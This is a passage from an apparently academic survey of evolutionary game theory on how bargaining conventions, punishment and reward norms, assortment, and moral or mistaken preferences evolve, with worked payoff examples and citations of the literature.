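Suppose that bargaining takes place between an upper and a lower class, and that everybody in the upper class demands 2/3 of the cake and everybody in the lower class 1/3. Nobody gains by deviating alone. A lower-class player who asks for half gets nothing, and an upper-class player who asks for half gives up a sixth of the cake.

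This convention is as unequal as the greedy-modest mix but wastes nothing, since every pair uses up the whole cake. Greedy players meet only modest ones, so the index of assortativity is −1. Visible class membership lets greedy players avoid one another perfectly, which they could otherwise only approach by searching. It also isolates the first few members of the lower class who ask for half. They never bargain with each other, so contact within their own class cannot improve what they get from the other class.

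In 1999 Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young published a simulation in which each player carried a tag, remembered what recent partners with each tag had demanded, and usually chose the best reply to those demands. Although the tags had no inherent meaning, unequal conventions between players with different tags arose by chance and could last a very long time.

In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) model how unequal conventions end. Rich and poor players choose between an unequal and an equal contract, and produce nothing if their choices differ. The examples include sharecropping, forms of address and segregated buses in the US South, where any passenger, white or black, who ignored the seating rule would have held up the bus.

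If the contracts have the payoffs of the cake game, the unequal one gives the rich 2/3 and the poor 1/3, and the equal one gives everyone 1/2. Under the unequal convention, the rich switch to the equal contract if more than 4/7 of the poor insist on it, and the poor switch if more than 2/5 of the rich offer it. Under the equal convention, the poor switch to the unequal contract if more than 3/5 of the rich insist on it, and the rich switch if more than 3/7 of the poor accept it.

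If mistakes are random and the classes are the same size, the easiest way to move from inequality to equality is for 2/5 of the rich to offer equal terms by mistake. The easiest way back is for 3/7 of the poor to accept unequal terms by mistake. Equality takes more mistakes to overturn, so it is selected in the long run. Young had earlier proved a more general result, that evolution favours contracts that are efficient and treat the worse-off class well.

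Hwang and colleagues objected that, historically, unequal conventions have usually ended because the people they harmed defied them, and seldom because the privileged neglected to insist on them. They therefore let players deviate mostly towards the contract that would be better for their own class. In the extreme case, only the poor deviate from the unequal convention and only the rich from the equal one. They cite supporting laboratory evidence. In one experiment, subjects deviated from the best reply 21 per cent of the time when it was the option they liked less, and 2 per cent of the time when it was the one they preferred.

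When players defy a convention deliberately, class sizes become decisive. Leaving the unequal convention now requires 4/7 of the poor to defy it, and leaving the equal convention requires 3/5 of the rich to do so. Suppose there are ten rich players, each player who would gain from a change defies the convention with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and the other class adjusts before the defiant players give up.

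| Poor players | Needed to end inequality | Average wait | Needed to end equality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 of 10 poor | 6,800 periods | 7 of 10 rich | 110,000 periods |
| 20 | 12 of 20 poor | 17 million periods | 7 of 10 rich | 110,000 periods |

When the rich and poor are equally numerous, the population spends most of its time at the equal convention. When the poor are twice as numerous as the rich, it spends nearly all its time at the unequal one. A given fraction of a group is less likely to defy a convention at the same time by chance if the group is larger, so being more numerous is a disadvantage for people who do not coordinate. In large populations with these payoffs, the unequal convention is selected when the poor outnumber the rich by more than 5 per cent. A class whose members defy the convention less often is at the same disadvantage as a larger one.

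The selected convention can also be inefficient. If the unequal contract pays the rich 0.6 and the poor 0.2, it produces a fifth less than the equal one, but it is still selected if there are more than 1.31 poor players for each rich one. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern on networks where the poor mostly deal with people nearby and the rich deal more widely. Their result depends on people defying the convention independently. Organised strikes and boycotts, which their main model leaves out, remove much of the disadvantage the poor have from being more numerous.

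Group size has a different effect while a convention is still forming, when it can disadvantage the smaller group. If people meet at random and a minority makes up a tenth of the population, minority members have nine tenths of their meetings with the majority, while majority members have only a tenth of theirs with the minority. Minority members therefore learn how to bargain with the majority much faster than majority members learn how to bargain with them. Justin Bruner and O'Connor have both studied the disadvantage this can create.

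Suppose a minority and a majority play the cake game with possible demands of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the minority adapts so quickly that the majority has hardly changed. If every starting mix of demands in the majority is equally likely, the minority's best choice is to demand 1/3 for 5/12 of the starting mixes, 1/2 for another 5/12, and 2/3 for only 1/6. The majority adapts afterwards, and learns to demand 2/3 from a minority that demands 1/3. The minority therefore ends up with the smaller share two and a half times as often as the larger one, although its members are no different from anybody else and everyone meets at random.

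## Norms kept up by punishment and reward

In the bargaining games, anyone who broke with a convention lost the deal, so the convention needed no enforcement. But people who ignore a norm against overfishing or jumping a queue gain by it unless somebody punishes them. Enforcing the norm takes effort or risks a quarrel. A norm tends to last once most people enforce it, but the first few enforcers usually end up worse off.

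### Punishers in pairs

The running prisoner's dilemma can be extended with a punisher, who cooperates and, after meeting a defector, gives up 1 to reduce the defector's payoff by 2. Two punishers earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, as before. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher earns −1 and the defector earns 2. If a share x of the population punishes and everyone else defects, then under random matching, punishers earn an average of 4x − 1 and defectors earn 1 + x. Punishers do better when x is above 2/3.

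The fines turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A lone defector among punishers earns 2 while the punishers earn 3, so the norm is stable once it is common. A lone punisher among defectors earns −1 while the defectors earn 1, because punishers lose the most from punishing when nearly everyone defects.

In the two-pool process, the punishers' lead is 2α + (1 − α)(3x − 2). The tipping point is

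x* = 2/3 − 2α/(3(1 − α)),

which is 1/2 at α = 0.2 and zero at α = 1/2. With rare random mistakes, the punishing norm is therefore selected in the long run when α is above 0.2.

Plain cooperators, who never fine anyone, can enter once α exceeds 1/3, a lower threshold than punishers face, because they don't lose payoff by imposing fines. Fines therefore make cooperation harder to start in this game. But they also make it easier to keep, because established punishers can resist defectors without any assortment, whereas plain cooperators always need α above 1/3.

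Punishment sustains cooperation only while enough people punish. In a population of punishers, a plain cooperator, who does not punish, also earns 3, and earns more than the punishers whenever defectors are present, because punishing lowers their payoff. Economists call plain cooperators second-order free riders, since they benefit from punishment that others carry out. Under random matching, defectors can enter a mixture of punishers and plain cooperators once fewer than half are punishers.

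Assortment lowers the share of punishers needed to keep defectors out to (1 − 3α)/(2(1 − α)), which is a quarter at α = 0.2. Plain cooperators still do better than punishers, because both meet defectors equally often and only punishers lose payoff by punishing. The punishers' share can fall slowly, though. If mistakes keep defectors at 1 per cent and there are initially nine punishers for each plain cooperator, punishers fall to the required half of the population after about 220 units of time under random matching, and to the required quarter after about 410 at α = 0.2. Without fines, defectors took only 9.2 units to go from 1 to 99 per cent.

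A punisher in that population earns only 0.01 less than a plain cooperator, so a weak force favoring punishers can stop their decline. Henrich and Boyd (2001) proposed conformity, a tendency to copy the majority. Conformity protects punishment while most people are punishers, but otherwise works against it.

### Fines can enforce a useless norm

Fines can uphold behaviour that helps nobody. Suppose that a norm requires everyone to spend 1 on a pointless ritual, and that followers pay 1 to fine a non-follower 2. Two followers earn −1 each, two non-followers earn nothing, and in a mixed pair each earns −2. Under random matching, followers earn x − 2 on average and non-followers earn −2x, where x is the share of followers. The tipping point is again 2/3, so the useless norm is as hard to start or dislodge as the cooperative one.

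Assortment gives more weight to what people earn among their own kind. This favors punishers, who earn 3 with each other while defectors earn 1, but it hurts followers of the ritual, who earn −1 with each other while everyone else earns 0. The ritual's tipping point therefore rises to 2/3 + α/(3(1 − α)), and the ritual can no longer survive once α reaches 1/2.

| α | Cooperation with fines: tipping point | Punishers needed among cooperators to keep defectors out | Useless ritual with fines: tipping point |
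|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The idea that punishment can sustain useless norms goes back to *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992). The paper showed that a strategy can stabilise any costly behaviour if it punishes both those who fail to perform it and those who fail to punish. Second-order free riding is then no longer an advantage, because people who stop punishing are punished themselves.

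### Punishers in groups

Punishment can benefit the punisher in a group that stays together, because a punished defector may start to cooperate and the punisher then shares in the gains. In the pair game, defectors kept defecting after being fined, so the punisher got nothing back.

This return can make punishment worthwhile for the punisher alone. Henrich and Boyd report that in the 1992 model, punishment may then increase at first but cannot get beyond a modest frequency. If one punisher is enough to make a group cooperate, a second adds costs but no benefit. So punishers do well in groups that would otherwise have none, and such groups become scarce as punishers spread.

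In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) studied the case where one punisher is not enough. Groups of 18 last 25 periods on average. Contributing costs c and produces a benefit b, which the group shares equally. Before the first period, punishers send a costly signal that they are willing to punish. They punish only if at least τ other members also signalled, and otherwise they defect. Non-punishers defect until someone punishes them and cooperate afterwards.

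Punishers also share the work. Each punisher's cost of punishing one defector is 1.5c divided by the square of the number of punishers. A lone punisher would bear a cost of 1.5c, whereas four would bear about 0.09c each and less than 0.4c in total. If the total cost stayed the same however many punishers there were, they would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

Selection favours punishers only through groups that contain exactly τ + 1 of them, where cooperation would collapse if one stopped punishing. In smaller groups punishers lose fitness by sending a signal that achieves nothing, and in larger groups any one of them could stop punishing and gain fitness without ending cooperation.

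When groups form at random, a population without punishers is stable for every τ above zero, because a rare punisher is almost never grouped with another. If b is 4c, a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers also exists for every such τ, but a population reaches it only if the share of punishers starts above a tipping point. If b is 2c, the stable mixture exists only when τ is at least 3. A higher τ raises both the share of punishers in the mixture and the tipping point.

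Boyd and colleagues then set relatedness within groups to 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. With b = 4c, punishers now increase when rare if τ is 1, 2 or 3, so the population without punishers is no longer stable. With b = 2c, rare punishers still cannot spread.

A short calculation shows why the limit is near three. If each of a rare punisher's 17 companions is independently a punisher with probability 0.07, the punisher finds at least one other 71 per cent of the time, at least three 11 per cent of the time, and at least four less than 3 per cent of the time. Each success leads to about 25 periods of cooperation, which can make up for the failures when punishers succeed one time in nine, but not when they succeed one time in 37.

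Cooperators who don't punish would need far more assortment in the same groups. A contributor gets back b/18 directly, and relatives receive the rest of the benefit in proportion to relatedness. With b = 4c, selection favors contributing only if relatedness is above 0.21. The ability to punish therefore lowers the assortment needed to start cooperation from 0.21 to 0.07 or less, whereas in the pair game it raised the requirement from 1/3 to 1/2. The results differ because, in the group model, punished defectors start cooperating and punishers act only when others will join them.

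The result persists in groups of 72, and relatedness can be lower if the benefit is somewhat larger relative to the cost. Second-order free riders, who contribute when enough people have signalled but never punish, can also enter the population. They replace the non-punishers and leave the frequency of punishers almost unchanged, because groups with too few punishers still lose cooperation. With a threshold of τ = 3, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains available with higher thresholds. Assortment at this level does not move the population to those higher thresholds, because punishers with higher thresholds cannot invade those with lower ones.

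The model assumes that only punishers punish and that they target only defectors. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), a reply to the model, challenges this assumption. In the pair game, if defectors also pay 1 to fine cooperators 2, a punisher who meets a defector ends up with −3 and the defector with 1. The tipping point under random matching is still 2/3, but the α that punishers need to spread when rare rises from 1/2 to 2/3. While cooperators are absent, these hostile defectors have nobody to fine and earn as much as other defectors, so selection does not remove them.

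### Opting out

Rare punishers can also get started more easily if people can refuse to take part. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by Christoph Hauert and co-authors in which some people leave the collective project for a solitary activity. Without that option, punishers can eventually replace defectors by chance, but most of the time there is neither punishment nor cooperation.

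Suppose that when a player opts out of the running game, both that player and the partner earn 1.5. Opting out then beats defecting in a population of defectors, who earn 1 from each other. Once nearly everyone has opted out, a punisher earns 1.5 from most encounters and 3 from another punisher, and pays for a fine only in the rare meeting with a defector. Punishers then increase even under random matching if they outnumber the remaining defectors by more than five to three.

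Boyd and colleagues object that the population in Hauert's model cycles among cooperation, defection and opting out, and they consider their own model a more realistic account of human cooperation. Opting out also doesn't help when people cannot stop using the shared resource, such as the air in a city.

### Rewards between defectors

Rewards use few resources when few people cooperate and many when everybody does, because every cooperator must then receive one. Fines follow the opposite pattern. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, where players interact within separate groups, people who like to reward can invade a self-interested population but never displace it. People who like to punish either vanish or take over the whole population, and the presence of rewarders makes it easier for punishers to take over.

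Most early models of reward allowed people to reward only cooperators. Pal and Hilbe (2022) removed that restriction in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*. In their game, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 4, and the recipient can then give up 1 to give the donor 3. A recipient may reward donors who cooperated, donors who did not, both or neither. Rewarding defectors is called antisocial reward. Each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient.

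In a population of defectors, rewarding is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who rewards defectors loses 1 and gives the partner 3 in half of all games. On average they lose 0.5 per game and give 1.5, the same 1:3 ratio as in the running example. Under random matching, defectors who never reward do better. But in the two-pool process with α above 1/3, defectors who reward each other spread among defectors who do not.

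Assortment can therefore support a bad norm. Defectors who reward one another earn 1 each on average, and those who never reward earn nothing. Cooperators who reward cooperators earn 2.5. Assortment favours strategies that do well among their own kind compared with the other strategies present, and in a population of defectors even the best of these may be poor. Anyone there who stops rewarding defectors meets more people who also give no rewards.

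In Pal and Hilbe's version of assortment, players are ξ times as likely to meet any particular player who shares their strategy as any particular player who does not, so players with a rare strategy still seldom meet each other. At ξ = 3, antisocial rewarders earn more than non-rewarding defectors only when they make up between 18 and 82 per cent of the two types, so when rare they must reach 18 per cent by chance before selection favours them.

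Pal and Hilbe simulated 100 players who could use any of the 16 combinations of giving and rewarding, and varied assortment from none to nearly complete. Antisocial reward reached a majority only at intermediate assortment, around 2/3 on their scale, and only when players knew almost nothing about each other's habits. This happened over a slightly wider range of conditions when rewards were worth more than the original benefit. Under other conditions, assortment strongly favoured cooperation and the rewarding of cooperators, even where full cooperation was not a Nash equilibrium.

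### Reputation for rewarding

The other variable in these simulations was λ, the probability that a donor knows how the recipient rewards. A donor who knows can choose to give only to people who reward giving. Someone who stops rewarding saves the cost of the reward, 1, but loses the benefit of 4 with probability λ. Rewarding cooperators is therefore stable among such donors when λ is above 1/4 or, in general, above the cost of the reward divided by the benefit of cooperation. This holds under random matching, so reputation can keep rewarding stable, as assortment does when players are anonymous.

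Reputation can also help a population escape the bad norm. Suppose α = 1/2 and everyone is an antisocial rewarder who defects by default but would give to anyone they knew to reward giving. Each earns 1. A newcomer who rewards only cooperators earns 0.75 + 2λ, since some donors learn of the policy and cooperate. Newcomers can therefore invade only if λ exceeds 1/8.

Antisocial reward is a greater threat if rewarding someone also benefits the rewarder, as with a shared meal. Rewarding everybody is then beneficial in the short run, and defecting while rewarding other defectors is an equilibrium. In the simulations, populations still seldom ended up at this equilibrium unless λ was small.

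In larger groups, rewarding attracts second-order free riders just as punishing does. Suppose four people share a project that doubles their contributions, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the rewards from the other three total at least 0.5. If each reward is worth 0.2, contributors need all three, so anyone who stops rewarding loses the others' cooperation. If each is worth 0.4, two are enough, so one member can stop rewarding and the others will still contribute. Larger rewards thus make universal rewarding less stable. When strategies change at random often enough, rewarders and free riders settle into a lasting mixture, much like the punishers and non-punishers in groups of 18.

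Pal and Hilbe argue that mafia members reward each other for helping the organisation, which is cooperation from the members' point of view. They therefore disagree with people who cite the mafia as an example of antisocial reward. On this reading, the mafia does harm because its cooperation extends so narrowly. Rewards promote what benefits the people who give them, who may be a small part of everyone affected.

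### Norms that differ between groups

If people mostly meet members of their own group, groups can settle on different norms. Population geneticists measure such differences with F_ST, the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform but groups differ. When people meet at random within large groups and never outside them, F_ST equals the index of assortativity across the whole population.

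Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, asked when a larger F_ST helps a trait that makes a group better off. With the payoffs a, b, c and d in their usual order and x as the share of the trait, a small increase in F_ST raises the trait's advantage by an amount proportional to

(1 − x)(a − b) + x(c − d).

Here a − b is what a player with the trait gains when a partner also has it, and c − d is what a player without the trait gains from such a partner. If both are positive, greater differences between groups always help. Both are positive in hawk-dove and for the punishing norm, where they are 4 and 1. Greater differences also help in the stag hunt, where the gains are 4 and 0.

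The effect can reverse if non-users lose from meeting users. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both use a new standard, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. The gains are then 2 and −1, and the expression changes sign when the new standard reaches two thirds of the population. Below that share, differences between groups help the new standard spread because its users meet each other more often. Above it, they slow the spread because groups that keep the old standard have less contact with the majority. The new standard takes 1.3 units of time to go from 90 to 99 per cent if everyone mixes and 2.4 if groups are completely separate. For the useless ritual the gains are 1 and −2, so separation slows its disappearance once it is below a third of the population.

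Separation does more damage when people benefit from being different, as with two trades that need each other. Suppose two people in different trades earn 3 each when they meet, two members of trade A earn 1 each, and two members of trade B earn nothing. In a fully mixed population, 60 per cent choose trade A and everyone earns 1.8, the highest possible average. At F_ST = 0.5, the share in A is 80 per cent and everyone earns 1.2. At 2/3 and above, trade B disappears and everyone earns 1, because people in isolated groups cannot find partners from the other trade.

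A norm's spread also depends on whether people move between groups or only ideas do. In the running game, a village of punishers keeps its norm as long as incoming defectors replace less than a twelfth of the villagers per unit of time. Punishers moving into a village of defectors must replace more than a third of the villagers per unit of time to establish the norm. Migration in both directions therefore tends to destroy the norm at rates too low to spread it. The same thresholds apply to the useless ritual, because its followers' lead over non-followers is also 3x − 2.

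Copying between villages can spread the cooperative norm and end the useless ritual. Suppose nobody moves, but villagers sometimes compare their earnings with those of someone from the other village and copy that person with a probability proportional to the difference. Punishers earn 3 and defectors at most 2, so nobody in the punishing village copies an outsider. The defecting village adopts the norm if more than about 17 per cent of its comparisons are with punishers. A village with the useless ritual abandons it if only 7 per cent of its comparisons are with a village that has none.

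This depends on the norm being the reason one village earns more. If the ritual village also had better land, worth an extra 2 to each member, its members would earn 1 and their neighbours 0. The neighbours would adopt the ritual once about 17 per cent of their comparisons were with that village, and would end up earning −1.

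## Evolving preferences and evolving meeting patterns

In the models so far, players mostly inherited or copied a strategy. In another approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, preferences evolve instead. Players do whatever best satisfies their own preferences, which may be selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality, and the payoffs they earn determine whether those preferences become more common. The enjoyment someone gets from cooperating doesn't count towards these payoffs.

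Which preferences evolve depends largely on whether players can see each other's preferences. People may be careful around someone with a known taste for revenge, so the taste can benefit that person, but a hidden taste has no such effect. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that, under random matching, only efficient outcomes survive if everyone's preferences are visible, while self-interested behaviour survives if they are hidden.

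### Moral motives when preferences are hidden

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but dropped random matching. Players know how often their own type meets each type, but not which type their present partner belongs to. Write π(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against y. A player whom Alger and Weibull call homo moralis chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

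where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first part is the player's actual payoff. The second is the payoff the player would get if the partner did the same thing, which is a version of Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish.

Selection favours κ = α. As in Iyer and Killingback's model of investments, incumbents who play x earn π(x, x), and a few newcomers who play y earn (1 − α)π(y, x) + απ(y, y). Incumbents with κ = α would use this same expression to judge a switch to y. Since they already play the strategy that maximises it, no newcomer can earn more than they do. If incumbents behave differently from such a player, some newcomers can earn more by playing another strategy.

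Under random matching α is 0, so the favoured preferences are purely selfish. Between siblings in Bergstrom's model α is 1/2, and players give equal weight to the selfish and moral parts of their preferences. Here α is the value that the index approaches as newcomers become rare. The result also predicts selfishness where that value is zero, as when people pair up more readily with their own kind.

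For example, suppose that each unit a player contributes to a joint project earns both partners 1, and that contributing x costs the contributor x²/2. A Homo moralis player with degree of morality κ contributes 1 + κ. Selfish players (κ = 0) therefore contribute 1, and earn 1.5 each when paired together. If α is 1/2, rare newcomers meet each other half the time. Newcomers who contribute 1.5 earn 1.375 with selfish incumbents and 1.875 with each other, or 1.625 on average, so they spread. Once everyone contributes 1.5 and earns 1.875, rare newcomers who contribute either 1 or 2 average only 1.75, so they don't spread.

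In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's actual payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. If both partners switched from defecting to cooperating, each would gain 2. Homo moralis therefore cooperates if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, that is, if κ is above 1/3. When κ = α, players start to cooperate at the same level of assortment at which cooperators spread when strategies evolve directly.

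The two approaches can differ when benefits are not additive. If a defector earns 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, the formulas in the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012), give no cooperation up to α = 1/4 and full cooperation from α = 2/3. Between those values, everyone cooperates with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), which is 43 per cent at α = 0.4. At the same α, a population of fixed cooperators and defectors settles at one third cooperators. As in hawk-dove, the outcome depends on whether individuals can randomise.

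Alger and Weibull (2016) extended the main result to groups of any finite size.

### Morality or altruism?

An altruist who adds α times the partner's payoff to their own also cooperates in the running prisoner's dilemma example when α is above 1/3. In the stag hunt, altruists and moral players can behave differently. An altruist among hare hunters never hunts stag, because hunting stag alone lowers their own payoff by 3 and does not help the partner. A moral player imagines the partner switching too, and hunts stag when κ is above 3/4. Below 3/4, moral players can still get stuck at all-hare, so moral preferences do not solve the problem of equilibrium selection.

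In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) give a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem. In their game, the benefit to a pair depends more on the larger of the two partners' efforts than on the smaller. With α = 1/2, moral players each make an effort of 1.5 and earn 3.75. Newcomers who are indifferent between efforts of 1.45 and 1.55, and choose each half the time, earn about 3.7512. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a minor failure and repair the theorem by excluding newcomers with preferences of this shape.

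They also show that altruism can be stable where morality is not if players randomise. A moral player can ask "what if my partner did the same?" about each single act or about the habit of randomising. In the running hawk-dove game with α = 0.2, players who ask it about each act play hawk a quarter of the time and earn 0.875. Newcomers who play hawk a third of the time earn 0.889 among them, so they spread. Altruists with a weight of 0.2 on their partner's payoff play hawk a third of the time, as do moral players who ask the question about the habit. Akdeniz and colleagues prove that if any preference is stable in such games, its holders behave like altruists with weight α. Alger and Weibull treat the habit as the strategy in games like hawk-dove, which avoids this problem. Altruists also remain stable, and the original moral players do not, when partners can coordinate on playing different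 roles.

Akdeniz and colleagues doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain human morality. Human groups are not especially assorted genetically compared with those of other species, and people are unusually good at working out what others want. Human morality also extends to unrelated people.

### When wrong beliefs spread

Players with the same motives can still act differently if they hold different beliefs about the world. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, Gavrilets and Seabright (2025) modelled a mix of zero-sum situations, where one player can gain only at the other's expense, and positive-sum situations, where cooperating benefits both. Competitively biased players always recognise a zero-sum situation, but mistake a positive-sum one for zero-sum with probability δ. Cooperatively biased players make the opposite mistake with the same probability.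 Each player then puts effort into competing or cooperating, depending on which kind of situation they think they are in.

Let r₀ be the net gain from effort put into competing in a zero-sum situation, and r₁ the net gain from effort put into cooperating in a positive-sum one. A player who mistakes one kind of situation for the other loses r₀ + r₁, because the player misses the available gain and wastes effort suited to the other kind. Under random matching, players with the more accurate view therefore spread, so cooperatively biased players spread only if fewer than half of situations are zero-sum.

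Mistakes affect the partner too. Someone who mistakenly cooperates in a zero-sum situation does not compete, which leaves the partner better off by 2r₀. Someone who mistakenly competes in a positive-sum situation contributes nothing, and the partner loses 2r₁. When like meets like, cooperatively biased players get the benefit of each other's mistakes, and competitively biased players suffer from each other's. Cooperatively biased players then win as long as the share of zero-sum situations is below

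q* = ½[1 + α/(1 + α(r₁ − r₀)/(r₀ + r₁))].

If r₀ and r₁ are equal, the threshold q* is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.2 this is 60 per cent, so if 55 per cent of situations are zero-sum, the less accurate belief spreads. The relative size of the gains matters little at this level of assortment, since q* is 61 per cent if r₀ is three times r₁ and 59 per cent if r₁ is three times r₀.

Assortment does not always favour optimism. Gavrilets and Seabright describe an earlier model by Bergeron and co-authors in which effort helps the person who makes it but often hurts the partner. In that model, assortment eliminates the accurate belief about the payoff from effort and favours a moderately discouraging one, because people who hold back tend to meet others who hold back.

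### Stability that comes and goes

In the worldviews model, more assortment steadily helps one side. This must happen when preferences are fixed, because newcomers earn α times what they get from each other plus 1 − α times what they get from incumbents. If incumbents resist newcomers at both α = 0 and α = 1, they also resist them at every value in between.

This no longer holds when players learn. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study people who fit a model of the world to their experience but never consider the true explanation. In an example from an earlier draft, two players each choose one of three actions, here called grabbing, sharing and holding back. Their choices determine each player's chance of winning a prize. Mistaken players consider two versions of the game, one optimistic about sharing and one pessimistic, and adopt whichever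 fits their experience better.

| Own choice and partner's choice | True chance of winning | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab, with any partner | 0.25 to 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share, partner grabs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share, partner shares or holds back | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hold back, partner grabs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hold back, partner shares or holds back | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

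Grabbing is in fact always best, so players with a correct model always grab, and win 25 per cent of the time against each other. Everyone can tell which group a partner belongs to. Mistaken players share when they meet a grabber, whichever version they believe, and win 20 per cent of the time. When they meet each other, they share and win 40 per cent of the time if they believe the optimistic version, and hold back and win 20 per cent of the time if they believe the pessimistic one.

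At α = 0, rare mistaken players meet only grabbers and earn 0.20, so they die out. With some assortment, their meetings with grabbers keep them optimistic, because the optimistic version predicts those meetings correctly. They then share with each other as well and earn 0.2 + 0.2α on average, which exceeds the incumbents' 0.25 once α passes 0.25. But the optimistic version predicts 80 per cent for sharing with another sharer, when the true figure is 40. This error matters more as mistaken players meet each other more often, and once α passes about 0.56 they can no longer stay optimistic and keep sharing. At α = 1 they hold back and earn 0.20. Players with the correct model therefore resist the mistaken ones at α = 0 and at α = 1, but not between 0.25 and about 0.56.

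The mistaken players' share of the population matters for the same reason. At α = 0.5 they earn more than the others until they reach 12.8 per cent of the population, after which they meet each other too often to stay optimistic. The published paper describes the opposite pattern, in which a mistaken model does badly while rare and well once common, because its users learn something more useful from each other than from the incumbents.

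Assortment can also reverse which mistake selection favours. He and Libgober applied their approach to pairs of competing firms that each receive private information about demand. Firms that overestimate how similar their rival's information is to their own wrongly conclude that extra output hardly lowers the price, so they produce more, and rivals who recognise them produce less. Random matching favours moderate overestimation. If firms meet only their own kind, they cannot gain by making a different kind of rival produce less, and selection favours underestimating the similarity, which leads firms to produce less.

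### Voting on who meets whom

All of these results treat α as given, but people often have some say in whom they meet. In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015), the whole population changes α by continuous voting. Players whose last meeting was with someone using the same strategy tend to vote for more assortment if they did well and less if they did badly. Players who met someone using the other strategy tend to vote the opposite way. Doing well means getting a payoff above the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

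In the running prisoner's dilemma that midpoint is 2. Two cooperators earn 3 each and lean towards more assortment, and two defectors earn 1 each and lean equally strongly towards less. In a mixed pair, the cooperator's vote for more and the defector's vote for less cancel out. So α rises when cooperators are in the majority and falls when they are in the minority. Cooperation rises when α is above 1/3 and falls when it is below. The population ends up with either full cooperation and α = 1, or full defection and α = 0. If it starts with 40 per cent cooperators and α = 0.5, cooperation grows while assortment shrinks, and the outcome depends on which changes faster.

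Under the same voting rule, hawk-dove has a tipping point at an α of about 0.10. At that α, the two strategies earn the same when 39 per cent of players are hawks. Assortment grows if it starts above the tipping point and disappears if it starts below it.

Nax and Rigos studied four kinds of game in which defecting is the best reply to a cooperator. In most cases, either complete assortment or none was stable in the long run, regardless of how quickly voting changed assortment compared with how quickly strategies changed. They show that the highest average payoff a population can reach in equilibrium never falls as assortment, α, rises, so a population whose votes lead to random matching is often worse off than it could be. This happens because voters react to their last payoff instead of predicting what a change would do. For example, two defectors who meet will vote against assortment even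 when everyone else they could meet is also a defector.

In Wu's model, where a majority vote decides between segregation and integration, the risk-dominant convention is sometimes stochastically stable alongside the payoff-dominant one. Consider a stag hunt in which a stag hunter earns 4 with another stag hunter and nothing with a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 3 with anyone. Stag hunters want to meet each other and hare hunters are indifferent, so even a few stag hunters can carry a vote for segregation. They then earn 4 each, and the hare hunters switch to stag. Suppose instead that a hare hunter earns 3.5 with a stag hunter and 3 with another hare hunter. Hare hunters now want to meet stag hunters, so they vote for integration while they are the majority, and stag hunters earn less than hare hunters. Once stag hunters are the majority, they vote for segregation. Switching from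 either convention to the other takes mistakes by about half the population, so both are stochastically stable.

Leaders may also influence who meets whom. In *Social Connections and Cultural Heterogeneity* (Wu 2016), the leaders of two cultural groups put effort into connecting their own members. This raises assortment in the population, and the two cultures can then persist side by side.

### Newcomers who meet differently

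The effect on moral preferences is more serious if newcomers can bring their own way of meeting people. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton 2014, a working paper later published in a journal as Newton 2017) lets assortativity evolve along with preferences. Alger and Weibull's main result then fails. Any behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable, and so is any inefficient behaviour, meaning one for which some alternative would make everyone better off.

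In the running prisoner's dilemma, moral players cooperate when α is 1/2. Newcomers who both defect and meet people at random find a cooperator nearly every time, so they earn 4 while the incumbents earn 3. A population of defectors can also be invaded, because newcomers who cooperate and meet only each other earn 3 while the defectors earn 1. In the stag hunt, all-stag resists both kinds of newcomer, since it is a Nash equilibrium and gives everyone the highest payoff, but all-hare can be invaded by stag hunters who meet only each other. In hawk-dove, a population at half hawks can be invaded by doves who meet only each other, and a population of doves can be invaded by hawks who meet people at random.

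Alger and Weibull's newcomers cannot do any of this because the setting determines α. Children who grow up with their siblings, for example, cannot arrange to grow up among strangers. Nax and Rigos's newcomers are also bound by the α that the population voted for, so a lone defector in a fully segregated population cannot meet any cooperators. Moral preferences are therefore better protected where people are born into their social circle or a group controls how they mix than where each person decides how widely to mix.

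### Choosing partners as well as actions

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, drop the index of assortativity and let players choose their partners. Two partners can agree on any way of playing that both will want to stick to, and can toss a coin to decide their roles. An outcome is stable if no two players would both prefer to pair up with each other under some such agreement. Preferences that earn more across stable outcomes become more common.

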